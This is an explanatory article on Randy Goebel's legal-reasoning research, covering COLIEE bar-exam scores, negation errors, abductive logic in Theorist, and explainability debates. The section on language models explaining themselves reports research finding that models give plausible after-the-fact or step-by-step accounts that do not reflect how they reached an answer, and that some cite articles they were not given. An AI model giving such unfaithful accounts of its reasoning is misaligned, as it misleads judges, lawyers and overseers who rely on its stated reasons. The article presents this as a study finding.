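For Task 4, Ngo and colleagues also sorted questions into easy and hard, much as the Alberta team had done. A question was hard if its articles contained exceptions or if it required several articles. A language model checked the remaining questions for complications such as double negation. For easy questions, they gave the answering model 12 solved examples, six answered yes and six answered no. For hard ones, they gave it no examples and instructed it to follow a strict series of reasoning steps.

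They tried the method on past competitions before entering it:

| Test | Examples for every question | Reasoning steps for every question | Sorted into easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80.6% | 77.6% | 91.0% |
| 2019 | 79.1% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| 2020 | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| 2026 | 87.8% | 50.0% | 80.5% |

Sorting was best on all three past tests but not in 2026, when the reasoning steps alone did no better than chance. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the strict instructions made the model default to rejecting statements. The score of exactly 50% is consistent with this, since always answering "no" would score 50% on an evenly split test. The older questions and answers had also been public for years and may have been in the model's training data, which could have inflated the scores for 2018 to 2020.

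With that caution, the 2018 row gives a rough measure of progress. The program that won the 2018 competition scored 64%, though it had to find the articles itself. Eight years later, a language model that was given the articles could score 91% on the 2018 questions.

### Provisos and negation still cause errors

The winning Task 4 system made three mistakes. In two, most of the models treated an exception beginning with ただし ("provided that") as a negation of the main rule. The adult-ward article has the same structure, a rule followed by a proviso that limits it. In the third mistake, all nine models failed to distinguish "all" from "any". The 2017 program could not have distinguished them either, because its negation levels do not represent quantity.

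Goebel co-wrote studies in 2023 that tested GPT models on COLIEE questions and on negation. Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still make mistakes with negation. Alshehri and colleagues examined 4,825 written chains of reasoning by five models, of which 813 ended in a wrong answer. In 56.1% of Qwen3-235B's wrong chains, the reasoning left out a negation that was in the article. An older model, Qwen-2.5-72B, more often included the negation but got its scope wrong. DeepSeek-R1 cited articles it had not been given in 19.3% of its wrong chains.

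These percentages come from keyword searches, and a model can take account of a "not" without repeating it. They also cover only wrong answers, and if the models omitted negations just as often in correct answers, the omissions would explain little about the errors.

### Which models the scores cover

COLIEE admits only open models, whose weights anyone can download, released before July 2025. Ngo and colleagues confirm that the aim is to stop test questions from leaking into the models. Because the rules exclude newer models and proprietary ones, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the 2026 scores probably understate what the strongest current models can do. The test also leaves little room for stronger models to score higher, since only three errors remain to be corrected on 82 questions.

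Cao and colleagues tested proprietary models from 2025 on their JBE-QA dataset of 3,464 true/false statements. This test is harder than Task 4 in one respect, because the models do not receive the relevant articles and must rely on their training. The measure is the F1 score for identifying true statements, and random guessing would score about 0.49.

| Model | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
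| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0.814 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.077 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.707 | 0.716 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the 26 models and settings, and Qwen2.5-72B scored highest among the open models when given no examples. Most models did better on constitutional law than on civil or criminal law, and Opus 4.1 scored above 0.9 on constitutional law. Some of these exams, which date from 2015 to 2024, may have been in the models' training data, as may the older COLIEE questions.

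*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* reports that training on questions in their original form, with the statements kept together, led to much better results on the actual exam than training on JBE-QA's separate statements, even though it used far fewer questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.077 because the scoring program counted any answer that included an explanation as "false". Cao and colleagues had told the models to print only 1 for true or 0 for false, but Sonnet 4.5 usually added its reasons after the number. After seeing four examples of answers with only a number, it stopped adding reasons, and its score rose to 0.828.

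## Why does Goebel say a legal answer needs a justification?

Goebel was working on programs that give reasons decades before he started working on the bar exam. With David Poole and Romas Aleliunas, he built Theorist, a logic program they described in 1987. Theorist treats explanation as abduction, which means it looks for assumptions that would account for a given observation.

### How Theorist explains an observation

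A user gives Theorist a set of facts, F, which it treats as true, and a list of possible hypotheses, which it may assume. An explanation of an observation g is a set D of hypotheses from the list that passes two tests:

1. F and D are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other.
2. F and D together entail g.

Suppose the observation is that a buyer had the right to rescind a contract with a seller, and nobody knows why. The facts include two rules based on Article 96, which say that fraud and duress each give a right to rescind. The possible hypotheses are that the seller committed fraud and that the seller used duress. Either hypothesis, combined with the matching rule, entails the observation, so there are two explanations.

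Now add the fact that everything the seller told the buyer was true, along with a simplified rule that fraud requires a false statement:

| Hypothesis | Consistent at first? | Consistent after the new fact? | Still an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | No | No |
| Duress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the consistency test, fraud would still count as an explanation, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. But the new fact does not prove duress, because the buyer may have had some other ground for rescinding that the user left off the list.

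Theorist can handle rules with exceptions in the same way. The general rule that an adult ward's act can be undone goes on the list of hypotheses, and the proviso on daily purchases goes among the facts. Theorist can then apply the general rule if the ward buys a car, but not if the ward buys groceries, because applying it there would contradict the proviso.

### Reasons for the answer and causes of the answer

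A Theorist explanation justifies a conclusion by giving rules and facts that support it. The explanation is also faithful, because the program used those same rules and facts to reach the conclusion. Other systems can give a justification that does not reflect how they reached their conclusion.

The Alberta team's 2017 program can explain an answer faithfully without justifying it legally. When it answers "no" to an easy question, such as whether an adult ward may rescind a grocery purchase, anyone can trace the answer to a mismatch in negation levels, but a lawyer would not accept that mismatch as a reason. A language model might instead give a sound legal justification by citing the proviso on daily purchases, but this explanation would not be faithful if the model had actually answered "no" because of an accidental pattern in the wording.

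Goebel's research group is interested in both faithful explanations and justifications. According to Amii XAI Lab's *Vision and goals of the Amii Explainable AI (xAI) Lab*, systems for medical and legal decisions need supporting explanations as well as better accuracy. The lab also expects a system to maintain internal models from which it can explain its own performance, which means the explanations must be faithful. The lab's interest in legal argument is closer to justification. The expert systems of the last AI boom could explain their reasoning, but people had to supply the knowledge, and this did not scale. The lab hopes machine learning can build explainable models faster.

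The lab compares a good explanation to the work of a good teacher, who quickly finds what the student already understands and builds on it. *A Multi-component Framework for the Analysis and Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) develops this idea. Kim is its first author, and a University of Alberta publication list also credits Goebel and nine others. The framework has four components:

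- **Explicit knowledge:** the system represents the knowledge it needs for explaining.
- **Alternatives:** it can offer more than one explanation.
- **Audience:** it adjusts the explanation to what the person already knows.
- **Interaction:** the person can ask further questions.

The first component could support a faithful explanation if the system uses the same knowledge to reach its answers. The other three mainly give people reasons they can use. For example, a lawyer might want both the article that supports a claim and the one the other side will rely on, while a novice might first need to know what "rescind" means.

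### Is accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that their theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. He therefore thought it better to test carefully whether a medical AI system is reliable than to insist on understanding how it works.

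This argument works well for some legal tools. If a search program finds the right articles 99% of the time, a lawyer can use it without knowing how it ranks them, since the lawyer will read the articles anyway. The argument is harder to apply to a program that decides cases. COLIEE has an answer key, but a disputed case has none until the court rules, so nobody can measure the program's accuracy on that case. People who lose also need the court's reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

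London argues mainly against requiring people to understand the mechanism, and a justification does not require this. A judge can check that an article exists, that it is still in force and that the evidence meets its conditions without knowing anything about a neural network's weights. So the argument weakens the lab's demand for faithful explanations more than the demand for legal reasons.

### When language models explain themselves

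Unlike the 2015 network, language models can give reasons when asked. Kim and Goebel co-wrote a survey of the problems with such reasons, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker et al., 2025). The survey's experiments are on healthcare and self-driving cars, but the problems it describes also apply to legal answers.

If a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model writes a plausible account after the fact. It has no direct access to its own reasoning, so the account may not reflect how it reached the answer. Asking the model to reason before it answers does not guarantee a faithful account either. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of someone who has 10 apples, eats 3 and collects 5 more. A model that writes out 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 may have subtracted and added, or it may have recognised a familiar problem and filled in the steps. They cite work that found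 unfaithful reasoning in models as recent as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One alternative is to study the model from outside. The survey describes methods that approximate a model f, for inputs close to a particular question, with a simpler model g that people can understand. The method chooses g to make this total as small as possible:

mismatch(f, g) + λ × complexity(g)

The first term measures how much the two models' outputs differ near the question. The second penalises a complicated g, and λ sets how much simplicity matters.

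Suppose researchers wrote 20 variants of the third-party duress question, replacing "duress" with "fraud" in some and removing the words about negligence in others. They might find that a simple rule, "answer yes if the question says the other party knew", matches the model's answer on 18 of them. The rule would describe the model's behaviour fairly well and show that the model was ignoring the difference between fraud and duress, but it would be useless as a justification.

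The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to this approach in 2019. The simple rule describes the model incorrectly on the other two variants, and a user may not know which variants those are. If the rule matched the model every time, Rudin argued, nobody would need the original model. She recommended using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, and disputed the belief that such models are generally less accurate.

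Rudin's argument is strongest for data with a few meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions. Exam questions and statutes are ordinary text, and on these the 2017 program, which people can at least partly trace, scored more than 20 percentage points below the 2026 winners. That gap is too large to be due to chance.

It may be possible to keep some benefits of both. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a language model translated a problem into symbols and a separate solver worked out the answer. The derivation is faithful because the solver computes the answer from those symbols. The model could still mistranslate the problem, for example by extending the knowledge condition in Article 96 from fraud to duress, but a lawyer could read the translation and find the mistake. This design is close to Theorist, except that a language model supplies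 the facts and rules that people once had to write by hand.

### Case-based, rule-based and abductive reasoning

Goebel's more recent argument about what legal AI lacks appears in *LLMs for legal reasoning: A unified framework and future perspectives*, which *Computer Law and Security Review* published in 2025. A summary, Red Sky Alliance's *Can AI Think Like a Judge?*, describes three types of reasoning:

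| Type | What a lawyer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Compares the facts with earlier decisions | A court ruled for the buyer in a similar case last year |
| Rule-based | Applies a written rule to the facts | Theft requires an intent to deprive the owner permanently |
| Abductive | Looks for the most plausible account of the facts | A man was holding a knife near a person with a stab wound |

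COLIEE's Canadian tasks involve the first type and its bar-exam tasks mainly the second. The third matters most when the facts are in dispute. For example, the man with the knife may have stabbed the victim or picked the knife up afterwards. In Theorist's terms, both hypotheses can explain the observations, and a court needs further evidence, such as fingerprints or a witness, to rule one out. In a criminal trial, an innocent explanation that remains plausible can be enough to acquit, so a good justification for a conviction has to address the alternatives as well as cite the rule on wounding.

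Red Sky Alliance also says the paper reports an experiment in which AI systems partly handled the first two types of reasoning but consistently failed at abduction. Its summary includes no model names or scores, and the paper's title describes a framework, so the summary is weak evidence that the experiment took place and even weaker evidence about current models.

### The 2023 test of abduction

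Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) reported full results from an earlier experiment in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* They wanted to examine the belief that language models would soon replace lawyers. They considered abduction essential to a lawyer's work, so they tested whether models could do it.

They started from ART, an existing collection of short everyday stories. In one story, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and later comes home to a mess. The original task was to choose the better of two hypotheses, such as a thief getting in through the window or the wind blowing papers around at her office. Nguyen and colleagues objected that a model could succeed by picking the less bad option. They gave models one hypothesis at a time and asked whether this formula held:

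first observation AND hypothesis ⟹ second observation

They added examples from a program that generates logically valid arguments. They made more valid examples by swapping the first observation and the hypothesis, since the order of two premises doesn't matter in logic. They made invalid ones by negating the second observation, so that Jenny, for example, would come home to a house that was not a mess. The final dataset had 498,697 examples, half of them valid, and they set aside 13,191 for the test.

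| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT Base | 61.6% |
| BERT-PLI (legal) | 61.2% |
| NFSP (legal) | 58.1% |
| Legal BERT | 56.2% |
| BERTLaw (legal) | 53.7% |
| BERT Large | 50.0% |
| GPT-3, without training on the task | 49.6% |

None of the legal models beat BERT Base, a general model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that legal documents contain little material that would help a model learn abduction. They included GPT-3 only for reference, because it had no training on the task. BERT Large scored the same as a model that always gives the same answer, which may mean that its training failed.

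Nguyen and colleagues divide abduction into finding possible hypotheses and evaluating them, but the test also covers only the evaluation, because the models were given the hypothesis. Some of the labels are questionable. Jenny's story, for example, is plausible but not a strict logical entailment, because a thief could break in without making a mess. The examples are also everyday stories and generated arguments rather than legal disputes. The models did poorly on this task in 2023, but all of them are now far behind current systems.

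### Does AI fail at the yes/no decision?

Online summaries of Goebel's work make a broader claim. Red Sky Alliance says the yes/no decision is where AI "stumbles hardest", and Winsome Marketing's *AI Can Read Every Law Ever Written* says AI consistently fails at it. Neither quotes Goebel saying this.

The 2026 scores show that the claim is wrong for the bar-exam statements. Winsome Marketing also describes the questions as decisions about guilt or innocence, although COLIEE's bar-exam tasks use civil law.

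Because the exam's facts are settled, a high score does not show that a program could weigh conflicting evidence or write a convincing judgment.

Other researchers have started to evaluate the reasons themselves. In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) evaluated models on drafting the full reasoning section of a US court opinion, a harder task than writing summaries or basic legal advice. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, legal experts assessed essays written by language models and found limitations in the models' reasoning. The researchers also examined the models' hallucinations by hand. An essay exposes problems that a yes/no answer can hide, such as reaching the right result from an article that does not exist or overlooking an issue that the examiner expected the model to discuss.

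### Tools for judges and lawyers

Goebel has consistently argued for tools that assist legal professionals. In 2017 he hoped to have a program within five years that could check a legal decision for mistakes, according to The Gateway's *U of A professor working on AI program to help judges* (2017). He understood why people might worry about computers replacing judges, but said that if he were a judge, "I would want such a system for me to use". When a television station asked to film one of his "robot judges", he explained that it was only software.

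A checking tool of this kind would need to give reasons. If it only reported that a decision was wrong, the judge couldn't tell whether the decision or the program was mistaken. Paul Paton, then the university's dean of law, told The Gateway that he was excited about AI's potential but doubted that it could apply the ethical considerations lawyers use every day.

Later in 2017 Goebel became an adviser to ROSS Intelligence, which made AI software for legal research. In Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Co. ROSS Appoints AI Guru Randy Goebel As Advisor*, he welcomed the chance to make legal proceedings faster and more accurate. He later told Amii (2022) that a website could answer simple legal questions for people without lawyers, although it would not replace human expertise.

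In September 2025 Goebel supported ROSS in a US copyright case over its use of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. The trial court had rejected ROSS's fair-use defence, partly because its software returned existing judicial opinions and did not write anything new. Goebel and Ullman (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Randy Goebel and Larry Ullman*, argued that dividing AI into "generative" and "non-generative" makes no technical sense. They said ROSS's software first built a representation of what cases mean, so it could find relevant cases that used different words from the query. They describe Goebel's career in the brief but do not mention his appointment as an adviser to ROSS.

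The brief compares what such a system learns to an encyclopaedic "brain". In remarks that Winsome Marketing attributes to him, Goebel criticises language models with a similar comparison, likening them to a friend who has read all of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but does not understand "how the logic fits together". The two positions are compatible, since wide reading may be enough to find a relevant case but not to decide one. But his flat statement that modern language models "don't reason" is hard to reconcile with their 2026 results, unless reasoning requires a faithful chain of logic as well as correct answers.

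Winsome Marketing also reports that Goebel expects many separate tools for different legal tasks and considers it "absurd" to claim that a system capable of perfect judicial decisions is close. He is motivated partly by the Canadian Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *R. v. Jordan*, which limited how long a criminal case may take. Courts have had to halt serious prosecutions that ran over the limit. He says more about the unreliability of language models than he did in 2017, but he still wants judges to make the decisions and software to help them do it faster.
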